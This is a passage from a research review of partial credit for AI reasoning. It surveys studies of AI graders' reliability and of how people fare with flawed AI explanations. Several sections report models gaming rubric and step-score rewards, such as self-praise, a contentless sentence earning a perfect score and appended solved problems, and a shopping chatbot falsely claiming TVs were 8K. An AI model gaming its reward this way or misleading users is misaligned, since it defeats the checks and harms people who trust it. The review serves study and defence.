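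Wen and colleagues did not reward individual steps, so their study did not directly test process-based scoring. But their programming reward resembles a badly weighted rubric, because a program got full reward for passing two easy tests out of an average of 34. The researchers also trained models on true correctness, and these gave more correct outputs and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This supports outcome scoring, at least on tasks where the developer knows the right answer. All the models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators were short of time.

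### Training on rubrics

More recently, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with an AI grader deciding which rubric items each answer met. They used a weak grader in some runs and a strong one in others. A panel of three more capable models checked the results but did not influence training.

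Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited rubric items that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The strong grader removed most of the problem but still gave a good deal of credit by mistake.

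Both graders made the same kinds of mistake:

- In 36% of cases, an item required several things and the answer had only some of them.
- In 35%, the grader gave credit for something that the answer only implied or left out.
- In 29%, the answer had something related to the item but not what the item required.

The extra sentence in Trace B could earn credit in the last of these ways, because it is about double counting but does not subtract the overlap.

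Even accurate grading did not guarantee better answers. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong grader, the panel members compared its answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

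The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving out something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should contain is fairly easy, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. The seven-mark rubric for the counting problem has the same weakness, since it only gives marks for including things and deducts none for a false reassurance. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence on the cause is correlational. They also ran each setup only once, and every judge in these comparisons was a model.

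Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an AI grader a bias to find out which weaknesses a model exploits. They added a bonus to the score of any response with a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for the response itself or a particular format. They tried each of the four on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. On a health benchmark, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

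The model exploited some features much sooner than others, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to start earlier with features that were already more common in good responses. On instruction-following tasks, for example, exploitation began at step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful responses, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was less common in them. The pattern across the six runs is loose, but it is a bad sign for partial credit. Numbered steps, named theorems and an orderly layout usually accompany good mathematics, so a model might quickly learn to produce them whether or not the mathematics is good.

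### Training on step scores

Process reward models might seem harder to fool than a rubric grader because they score each step. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult school competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. They ran the training once with a model called Skywork providing the score and once with one called Qwen.

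With Skywork, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 out of 1, while the model never solved more than about 4% of the problems. With Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This earned a perfect score because Qwen's score for a trace was the score of its worst step, and a sentence with no mathematics contains no wrong step. The strict score in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, which multiplies the steps' validity scores together, would need some protection against the same problem.

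The researchers then checked how much of the gain with Skywork came from style. They took the trained model's solutions to new problems and reworded them without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.64, and rewording lowered it to 0.47. Style therefore accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest remained after rewording, but accuracy on the training problems was so low that this was hardly evidence of better mathematics.

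AIME problems are very hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so its accuracy would probably have stayed low under any reward. The experiment shows that step scores can rise without any improvement in results, but it doesn't show that rewarding those scores would harm a capable model. Xie and colleagues improved their model's accuracy with a reward that also depended on the final answer.

Combining the two kinds of reward doesn't always prevent gaming, though. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. Models trained on it added more and more steps. In another setup, a model attempted the problem, then appended a different problem that was already solved, and the grader gave it full reward. According to *Beyond Token Length* (2025), a model rewarded for using fewer steps shortened its work at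 first, but later began merging several steps into one paragraph.

Supporters of partial credit can point out that scoring final answers can go wrong too. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes mathematics training in which an AI verifier helped check the answers. Late in training, the reward calculated by a separate model dropped steeply, which suggests that the language model had learned to fool the verifier. All these failures come from a scorer that makes mistakes. But a program can check an answer against the correct one, such as 467, without error, while someone has to judge whether a step is sound or deserves three marks. Unless the steps are in a formal language, partial credit nearly always needs a fallible scorer.

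### Scoring consequences instead of impressions

People who want credit to follow measured benefit reply that a persuasive mistake would lose credit under their system because it lowers readers' results, even if readers rate it highly. For example, someone who believes the extra sentence in Trace B will answer 533 and get the question wrong, however helpful they found it.

This reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Wen and colleagues found that models rewarded for being correct misled people less than models rewarded for likely approval, but the researchers did not test rewarding models for their readers' results. TraceLift rewards a reasoning trace for improving its reader's results, but the reader is another model, which may not be misled by the same flaws as a person.

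A version that needs fewer resources keeps the ratings but shows raters the outcome first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customers, who chose a product or bought nothing and then rated the chatbot.

The researchers also measured how well each customer really did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked what the customer needed scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

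When customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training on those ratings made them more satisfied but worse off. Their average true score fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out before giving their ratings, training raised both satisfaction and the true score. Exaggerating no longer helped, because the simulated outcome did not depend on the chatbot's claims. The results were similar for advice on restaurants and courses, and a study with real people also found that both measures improved.

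For the counting problem, a rater could submit an answer and learn whether it was right before rating the trace. Liang and colleagues did not test anything like this on mathematical reasoning. The method also works best when the consequences are quick and easy to simulate. A shopper soon finds out that a television isn't 8K, but a rater of Kempe's proof would have had to wait eleven years to learn that it was flawed.

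### Keeping credit out of training

Another reply is to use partial credit for evaluating systems but never for training them. Tiwari and colleagues describe the weakness of process reward models as benign in passive evaluation but exploitable under training. Their results partly support this. Before any training, rewording a solution nearly always changed its score by less than 0.1, but after training, style accounted for 43% of the gain. But the reward models were unreliable even without training. When the researchers inserted a false assumption into a solution, one reward model lowered its score by only 0.15 on average.

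Selection also happens whenever a developer chooses between systems. In the example with four kinds of wrong answer, a system that makes six hidden errors scores 9.4 and one that makes two obvious errors scores 8.2, so a developer comparing them might release the worse one. Keeping partial credit out of training therefore reduces the pressure to hide flaws, but eliminating that pressure would require keeping the score out of release decisions too. The score would then be useful mainly for finding out why systems fail.

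Developers who train on rubrics can make them harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of every rubric at each training step, so the model cannot keep optimising for the same items. In tests on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, leaving out 30% to 50% of the items worked best. A stronger grader not used in training gave these models scores up to 3% higher on one benchmark and 7% higher on another, and the gap between its scores and the training grader's shrank. The improvements are modest, and the stronger grader could have blind spots too. Developers could also repair faulty rubrics before training starts, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes.

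Developers can also stop training before the damage grows. In the runs with a weak grader, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the training score kept rising after the panel's score had peaked, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. They found another measure that could, without a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score in every run. Stopping at that point only limits the harm, because the model has already received some undeserved credit.

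Another approach helps readers find flaws without changing the score. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT write arguments for and against each claim. This reduced overreliance on wrong explanations, but people were no more accurate than those who only read passages from Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues built a tool that marked 80% of the errors in a set of test traces, but only 31% of the steps it marked were wrong. Users said it helped them find errors, but the researchers did not measure whether users found more errors with it than in plain text.

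### Rewarding stated uncertainty

If confident mistakes are the problem, a score could give credit to a trace that marks the steps that might be wrong. Park and colleagues' experiment offers only weak support for this. Confident wording lowered the share of traces in which people reported an error, but hedged wording raised it by only three points over neutral wording, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding "possibly" throughout a trace encourages readers to be careful but doesn't show them which steps to check.

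A statement about a particular gap is more useful. October's First Proof rule exempted such statements from the penalty for false claims, but it applied to an evaluation, so it does not show how a model trained on it would behave. A model rewarded for any expression of doubt could learn to add the same warning to every answer, much as the models trained on medical rubrics could earn marks with standard disclaimers.

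The credit would therefore have to depend on whether the trace identifies the actual flaw. Trace B would earn it by including a statement that 533 is too high because the numbers in both lists have not been subtracted, but not by including a warning that the answer may contain mistakes. A grader then has to know where the flaw is, which is easy for the counting problem but hard for a research proof that nobody has checked.

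## Whether graders can score partly right reasoning reliably

Under the seven-mark rubric for the counting problem, Trace A gets 5 marks and Trace B gets 2. Those marks mean little unless a second grader using the same rubric would give similar ones. An empty page is easy to mark and a flawless proof is fairly easy, but partial credit is for work in between. If graders disagree most about that work, partial credit mostly adds noise, which is a good practical reason to count only correct results. If they agree reasonably well, crediting sound steps is workable, at least in evaluations, where no model is learning to exploit the grader.

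### Measuring agreement

Studies of grading often report a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the disagreement between two graders with the disagreement to expect if somebody shuffled each grader's marks at random among the solutions. For a scale with K possible marks,

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)².

Oᵢⱼ is the number of solutions that got i from the first grader and j from the second, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected after shuffling. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because the weights are squares, a disagreement of two marks counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

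Suppose two graders mark ten solutions as 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right).

| Number of solutions | First grader | Second grader | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, or 0.2 per solution. (The divisor (K − 1)² cancels, so the example leaves it out.) If the scores were shuffled, the first grader's 0s would be paired with a 2 half the time, which contributes 0.4 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.8. The first grader's 2s contribute another 0.8. The first grader's 1s contribute 0.2, because the second grader never gives a 1. The expected disagreement is 1.8 per solution, so κ = 1 − 0.2/1.8 = 0.89.

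The second grader recognised neither of the partly right solutions, but the score is still excellent because the graders agreed on the other eight.

Kappa can also look too low when most of the marks are the same. Suppose each grader gives eight 0s and two 1s, and they again differ by one mark on two solutions. The observed disagreement is still 0.2, but shuffling the marks would produce a disagreement of only 0.32, so κ falls to 0.38. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) warn about this effect and report several other measures alongside kappa.

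### How far experts agree

For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them. They designed each error to lower the score by a certain number of marks. About a third of the errors were gaps in the logic, and others included misapplied theorems and calculation mistakes. Two experts then marked the 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

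The experts' kappa was 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one mark of each other on 85%. They differed by more than two marks on three solutions. The research team wrote the flawed solutions itself, so outside experts might agree less.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, in which three experts marked 435 AI proofs of competition problems. More than one expert marked 41% of the proofs, and on those their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts could look at an AI's assessment before deciding, which may have made their marks more similar.

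Graders agree more often when they have less to decide. Ospanov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people judging only whether a proof was correct agreed about 90% of the time. But graders still disagree about some short answers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), three people marked 1,151 answers to physics questions from schools and textbooks. Most questions were worth only one or two marks, and all three people agreed on 77% of the answers.

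On this evidence, an expert's partial mark on a seven-point scale is usually accurate to within a point. That is precise enough to distinguish a nearly finished proof from a poor start, but not to determine whether a proof deserves a 3 or a 4. First Proof's referees had similar trouble deciding when a gap was minor.

### How close AI graders come

Experts are too slow to mark thousands of traces, so in practice partial credit depends on AI graders. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on the same 48 solutions. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.64 in a single run and 0.69 when the researchers averaged its marks over 16 runs. The averaged score is below the experts' 0.76 and just short of 0.70, the minimum the researchers adopt from educational testing.

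The table gives results for six of the models, averaged over 16 runs. "Excess" is the average number of marks the model gave beyond what it should have, so a negative figure means it gave too few.

| Grader | Kappa with reference solution and marking scheme | Excess | Kappa with neither | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
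| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.81 |

With only 48 solutions, small gaps between models mean little. The researchers also did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

Correlation can be a poor guide to how accurately a grader marks, because it ignores a constant shift in the marks, which kappa penalizes. On a second set of flawed proofs, all AI-written, GPT-4o's marks had a correlation of 0.53 with the intended ones but a kappa of only 0.12. It put the proofs in roughly the right order but gave them 3.4 marks too many on average.

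Ospanov and colleagues also tried a more elaborate procedure. The model writes a defence of every mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly picks one and rates how fair it is, concentrating on the more promising marks. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a kappa of 0.66, no better than averaging 16 ordinary runs.

AI graders also provide the clearest evidence that work in the middle of the scale is hard to mark accurately. Ma and colleagues built ProofGrader, which takes the median of five marks from OpenAI's o3 model. Its average error was 0.93 marks on their main set of proofs, but only 0.43 on a set from two much weaker models, where about 70% of the proofs deserved zero.

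### Graders that give too much credit

Mahdavi and colleagues first asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the errors in a proof and mark it in one pass, without a reference solution. They used two sets of AI proofs of olympiad problems, one from the competition website MathArena and one they had marked themselves. Kappa was 0.36 on the first set and 0.43 on the second.

The grader separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well, but it marked the incomplete ones much too high. It almost never gave a mark below 3, even to outlines that made no real progress. On the MathArena proofs, it came within one mark of the human grade 32% of the time. Giving every proof the most common mark would have done so 56% of the time.

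The researchers explain this by saying that the two tasks need different knowledge. A grader only has to find a gap to reject an incomplete proof. Judging how far the proof got requires knowing where its approach leads and how much work remains, and a grader may lack that knowledge if it can't finish the proof with that approach itself.

Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared o3's grading with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. Without this material, o3 gave weak proofs (those worth 0 to 2 marks) an average of 1.7 marks more than it did with it, and gave strong proofs 0.8 marks less. A grader without the material therefore pushes marks towards the middle, which blurs the differences that partial credit is supposed to measure. Across proofs of all qualities, o3's marks without the material were on average 0.9 higher than the experts' marks.

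The effect can be large. When o3 graded one proof of a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition without the material, it called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 marks. With the material, it found that an inequality in the proof fails for some values and gave it 1. The researchers read the 20 proofs on which the two versions of the grader differed most, and 80% of them combined sophisticated presentation with basic logical errors, the kind of persuasive mistake that opponents of partial credit worry about.

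The problem extends beyond olympiads. For *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts mark AI proofs for 272 university-level problems, then gave the proofs to seven AI graders with detailed rubrics. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%.

One algebra proof argued that a function leaves every rational number unchanged, but the argument assumed what it was meant to show. The expert gave the proof half marks, and all seven AI graders gave it full marks. The expert also gave a graph theory proof half marks because it never used the assumption that the graph is connected, which the result needs. GPT-5.2 Pro gave that proof 0.75 and deducted marks only because it was unfinished.

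### Graders that give too little

When given the reference solution and marking scheme, ProofGrader scored 10.8% of proofs at least two marks too high and 12.2% at least two marks too low. Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs it had badly misgraded and found several ways in which it was too harsh.

- It penalised false starts. One model made wrong claims, started again and reached a valid proof. People marked the final argument, but ProofGrader counted the early errors against it.
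- It charged twice for one flaw. A wrong final expression could lose the marks for several steps and then incur a further deduction for a major error.
- It treated small slips as fatal. In a geometry proof with one mislabelled point, it regarded everything that followed as unproven.

The first of these is a serious problem for scoring reasoning traces, because they contain many abandoned attempts. A mislabelled point resembles the slip in Trace A.

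Gonzalez and colleagues found that how strictly AI graders score depends on the subject. In combinatorics, on a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were too high by 0.36 and Qwen 2.5 Max's by 0.30. In complex analysis, Grok 4's scores were too low by 0.15 and DeepSeek-V3's by 0.14. The researchers suggest that experts in complex analysis accept standard steps without seeing them written out, while the AI graders require every detail. Lowering all of a grader's scores to correct for generosity would therefore make them less accurate in subjects where the grader is already too strict.

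The physics study also found harsh marking, but only for some kinds of work. AI graders ranked work in roughly the same order as human markers did, with rank correlations above 0.6 for answers to structured questions and above 0.83 for plots that students would produce with code. On 55 scripts of five short essays each, the AI graders marked more harshly than people when they had no examples, and their ranking was almost unrelated to the human one.

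Showing the AI graders example essays with marks brought their average mark close to the human average but didn't improve their ranking of the essays. Yeadon and colleagues point out that a marker could give five essays the right set of marks in reverse order, and the average and spread would still match perfectly. They also warn that unreliable human marks limit what any comparison can show, so the poor match on essay rankings may not be due only to the AI graders.

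### What makes the difference

Much of the variation comes from the information the grader is given. Ma and colleagues had o3 grade the same proofs with different information.

| Material given to o3 | Average error | Excess | Within one mark of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.68 | +0.92 | 50% |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65% |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 73% |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 77% |

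The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. Mahdavi and colleagues found the same. Their procedure collects several correct solutions, picks the one closest to the proof being graded, breaks it into steps and writes a rubric from them. Adding only the closest solution raised kappa from 0.36 to 0.42 on the MathArena proofs and from 0.43 to 0.55 on the others. The best versions with a rubric reached 0.73 and 0.72. One of these gave more marks to steps that are hard to think of, as the rubric for the counting problem does by giving three marks for subtracting the overlap.

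*QEDBench* seems to contradict this, because switching GPT-5.2 Pro from one rubric to another hardly changed its agreement with the experts. But both rubrics were detailed and specific to the problem, while the other two studies compared having such a rubric with having none.

A marking scheme may help graders partly because it gives them the experts' conventions. When Ma and colleagues replaced the experts' scheme with one that an AI wrote for the same problem, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20. The counting problem showed that two sensible schemes can value the same step differently, so part of the measured agreement reflects a shared choice of weights and isn't evidence that those weights are right.

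Extra material can also mislead a grader. GPT-5 Mini graded worse with the reference solution and marking scheme than without them. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that weaker models treat a scheme as a checklist and award most of the marks on each line. When Yeadon and colleagues gave graders false solutions to physics questions, the graders' marks became less accurate, which suggests that they relied on the solution instead of checking the physics. Their ranking of the answers remained reliable.

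An unfamiliar proof is hard to grade for the opposite reason, because the grading material describes a different argument. Trace C would get almost no marks under a rubric written for inclusion–exclusion, although its seven-in-fifteen pattern is sound. Ma and colleagues found that o3 was 0.30 marks too harsh on average when told to follow the marking scheme strictly, and that allowing equivalent steps removed the bias. Weaker graders did better with strict instructions, perhaps because they could not judge which steps were equivalent. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automatic grader from Google DeepMind was also sometimes too harsh on correct but unconventional solutions.

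### Why averages look better than single marks

Luong and colleagues built that grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, with a reference solution and marking guidelines for each. They compared its marks with those of experts on 840 proofs by 14 public models. The correlation between the models' average marks from the grader and from the experts was 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. But the grader still misjudged some individual proofs, most often by confusing "incorrect" with "partial", the distinction on which partial credit depends.

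Averaging explains part of this. Suppose the grader is typically off by 2 marks out of 7 on a single proof, and its errors on different proofs are independent. Over 30 problems, the error in the average shrinks by a factor of √30 to 0.37 marks, or about 5% of the full score. The experts' averages on the advanced problems ranged from 3% for the weakest model to 66% for the strongest, so an error of 5 percentage points hardly changes the models' ranking.

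The marking scale also affects what the correlation shows. Its guidelines give an incorrect proof 0 marks, a partial one 1, an almost correct one 6 and a correct one 7, so confusing incorrect with partial changes the score by only one mark. If the grader does this about equally often for every model, all the averages shift together and the correlation stays the same. Because of the gap between 1 and 6, a model's average mostly depends on how many correct or almost correct proofs it wrote. A correlation of 0.93 on this scale is therefore good evidence that the grader can recognise those proofs, but little evidence that it can score the rest.

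The correlation was lower, at 0.87, across 170 internal Google DeepMind systems. Many of those may have been close in ability, which would make them harder to rank.

The same researchers tested the grading of single proofs directly, using 1,000 examples divided roughly equally among the four categories. The best model, o3, was right 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. It had no reference solution or guidelines, so its task was harder than the automatic grader's, but 54% is still too low to rely on when judging a particular proof. Luong and colleagues recommend using their grader alongside human checking when individual marks matter.

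### Ranking systems and judging single answers

Partial scores can therefore support a ranking of systems when the systems differ clearly, the test has enough problems and the grader has a good marking scheme. Averaging removes random errors but not a bias towards one system. When Ma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, it gave its own proofs 1.4 marks too many on average and o3's proofs about the right mark. Experts gave o3 the higher average, but by less than 1.4 marks, so this grader would have wrongly ranked Gemini above o3. Adding more problems would only have made that ranking look more certain. A sample of expert marks for each system would reveal such a bias.

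Partial scores also help in choosing among several attempts at the same problem. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts marked all of them. The proofs that ProofGrader ranked highest averaged 4.14 marks out of 7, compared with 4.62 for the best possible choices. A version of o3 that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect chose proofs averaging 2.48, partly because it could not rank proofs with the same label. This is the strongest practical result for partial credit in these studies, and it shows that marks contain information that a pass or fail leaves out. However, a model trained to raise its marks might learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

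For a single answer, the marks are much less dependable. Suppose the true marks are 5 for Trace A, 2 for Trace B and 4 for Trace C, and that a grader's errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 2 marks, about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's in Ospanov and colleagues' test. The grader would rank B above A about one time in seven, and C above A more than a third of the time. An expert as consistent as the two in that test would almost never rank B above A, but would still rank C above A about 18% of the time. A wide gap in marks is therefore some evidence that one answer is better than another, especially if an expert gave the marks, but a gap of one mark is very weak evidence.

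All of these uses become doubtful on an open problem, where nobody can supply a reference solution or be sure which steps deserve marks. The AI and human graders in *PACE* came within a mark of each other on a few answers to open problems. This is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to rely on. Most attempts at such problems are weak, and without reference material, o3 overrated weak proofs the most.

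## Whether people do better with reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

Even a perfectly reliable grader could not tell from Trace B alone whether it helps its readers. Finding out takes an experiment with people, and the result that matters is how much better or worse they do with the AI than without it on the questions the AI gets wrong. Most experiments instead report accuracy over all questions. Because the AI is usually right, that average can rise even if its wrong answers do harm.

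### What an average can hide

For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited 650 people online to answer multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Participants answered some questions alone and others while chatting freely with either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. On the chat questions, a random half of participants had to answer alone before opening the chat.

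In that half, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after the chat and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If 60 people in 100 were right at first, 6 of them would switch to a wrong answer and about 22 of the other 40 would switch to the right one, leaving about 76 people right. That is a large gain, but some of it may come from having a second try, since nobody tried twice without the AI.

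These rates combine the AI's right and wrong answers, so they provide little evidence about the wrong ones. The gains probably came almost entirely from right answers. In a pilot, 63 of the 66 corrections matched the AI's answer, so the AI must have been right in those cases.

Chang and colleagues also compared people using the AI with the AI alone. People using GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone on 15% of questions and less accurate on 57%. With Llama, they were more accurate on 44% and less accurate on 39%. The difference between the models is partly a ceiling effect, because people can't be more accurate than a model on questions it always gets right, and there were more of these questions for GPT-4o than for Llama.

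People can outscore an AI without benefiting from using it. On the moral questions, Llama alone was right 49% of the time, people using it were right 72% to 74% of the time, and people with no AI were right 79% of the time. The lower scores among people using Llama could be due to chance, but there is no sign that it helped them.

The most relevant conversations are those in which a person using the AI correctly answered a question that the AI alone nearly always got wrong. In nearly half of them (49% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama), the AI had given the person the right answer, perhaps because the person asked the question differently. In the rest, people reached the right answer without getting it from the AI. Some may have learned something from its flawed reasoning, but others may have known the answer already or guessed from the four options. These conversations include only successes,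 so they don't show how often people failed on the same questions.

Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which people ended up wrong on questions that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. An experimenter who wants to isolate the AI's wrong answers therefore has to sort conversations by what each person saw, or show everyone the same fixed trace.

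### Questioning an unreliable model

People often cite an older experiment as evidence that users can get good answers out of an unreliable model. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied whether people could supervise a system that knew more than they did. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model that often made mistakes. One group answered MMLU questions. Another answered questions from the QuALITY dataset, each about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question.

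| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked once | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model did clearly better than either the model or people working alone. The participants described sensible ways of questioning it. They asked for single facts before requesting an answer, put each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, and reset the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. They learned to trust it on history but not on arithmetic.

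The results do not separate out the questions the model got wrong, and a much simpler strategy could explain the MMLU figures. Suppose people know some answers and guess among four options on the rest. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 42.9% of the answers, because 42.9 + 57.1 × 0.25 = 57.2. If they instead copy the model whenever they don't know the answer, and the model is equally accurate on the questions they know and the ones they don't, this strategy would produce the following results.

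| | Model right (57.2% of questions) | Model wrong (42.8%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| People who copy the model when unsure | 100% | 42.9% | 75.6% |
| Change | +42.8 points | −14.3 points | +18.4 points |

The predicted total, 75.6%, is almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed. The match is partly luck, because real knowledge isn't all or nothing and the participants did more than copy. But the calculation shows that people can gain 18 points overall while losing 14 points on the questions the model got wrong. They lose those points because they give up guesses that would sometimes have been right.

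Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) came to suspect something similar when they reanalysed the conversations in *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, we might expect people who had longer conversations to do better. But hard questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't show that the questioning was useless.

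On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no difference. People scored 76.8%, but would have scored only about 72% by copying the model when unsure. The model may have been more useful to them there because they could check what it said. They asked it for quotations and searched the story for those quotations.

The experiment has results from only four people on each task. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who did very well without help (84% and 89%) and so had the least to gain from it.

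### When people expect the AI to be right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on questions that people were unlikely to know anything about. The topics were medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

In the first experiment, 192 people gave a probability for each answer, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then gave new probabilities. Each person had four questions, three of which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when the researchers asked it beforehand. People's accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after, but GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%.

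People resisted wrong answers a little. On average, someone who began at 50% confidence in GPT-3.5's answer would have ended at 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong, which is still a substantial move towards a false answer. People ended up right in 72 (38%) of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5's earlier answer was wrong, counting anyone left at exactly 50% as wrong. That is well below the 55% they scored on all questions before the chat, although the questions in those 192 cases may also have been harder for people.

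The researchers read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, people had spotted contradictions in its responses, used the responses to piece together the right answer, or both. The other 12 included slips, a case of outside help and lucky guesses. Flawed help can therefore be useful, but it was in about one in five of the cases where the AI had started out wrong.

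Before the chat, a random half of the participants also read arguments for both answers written by GPT-4, a stronger model. They were more accurate than the others when GPT-3.5's earlier answer was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it is one of the few randomised results about what makes a wrong AI less harmful.

The second experiment is more relevant to wrong reasoning, because people read a fixed argument instead of chatting. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers gave a first probability, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right on three quarters of the questions. Half of the freelancers also got a list of points to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

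People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, so the list didn't help. Ten other people who searched the web without AI also scored 73%. If those ten were typical, GPT-4's reasoning barely helped on average. GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong, so any gain per question where it was right must then have come with a loss about three times as large per question where it was wrong. That conclusion is weakly supported because only ten people searched without AI, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

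Scores varied more among people without AI, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with about 5 among the 106 people who read GPT-4's arguments. Most of those 106 scored close to GPT-4's own 75%, and all of them scored below the top two people without AI, who got 90% and 88%. The arguments seem to have raised the scores of people who would have done badly and lowered the scores of people who would have done well.

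After researching a question themselves, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group that earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. A reader of Trace B might likewise become more confident after confirming that there are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, though neither check tests the step that fails.

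### Biased forecasts that still helped

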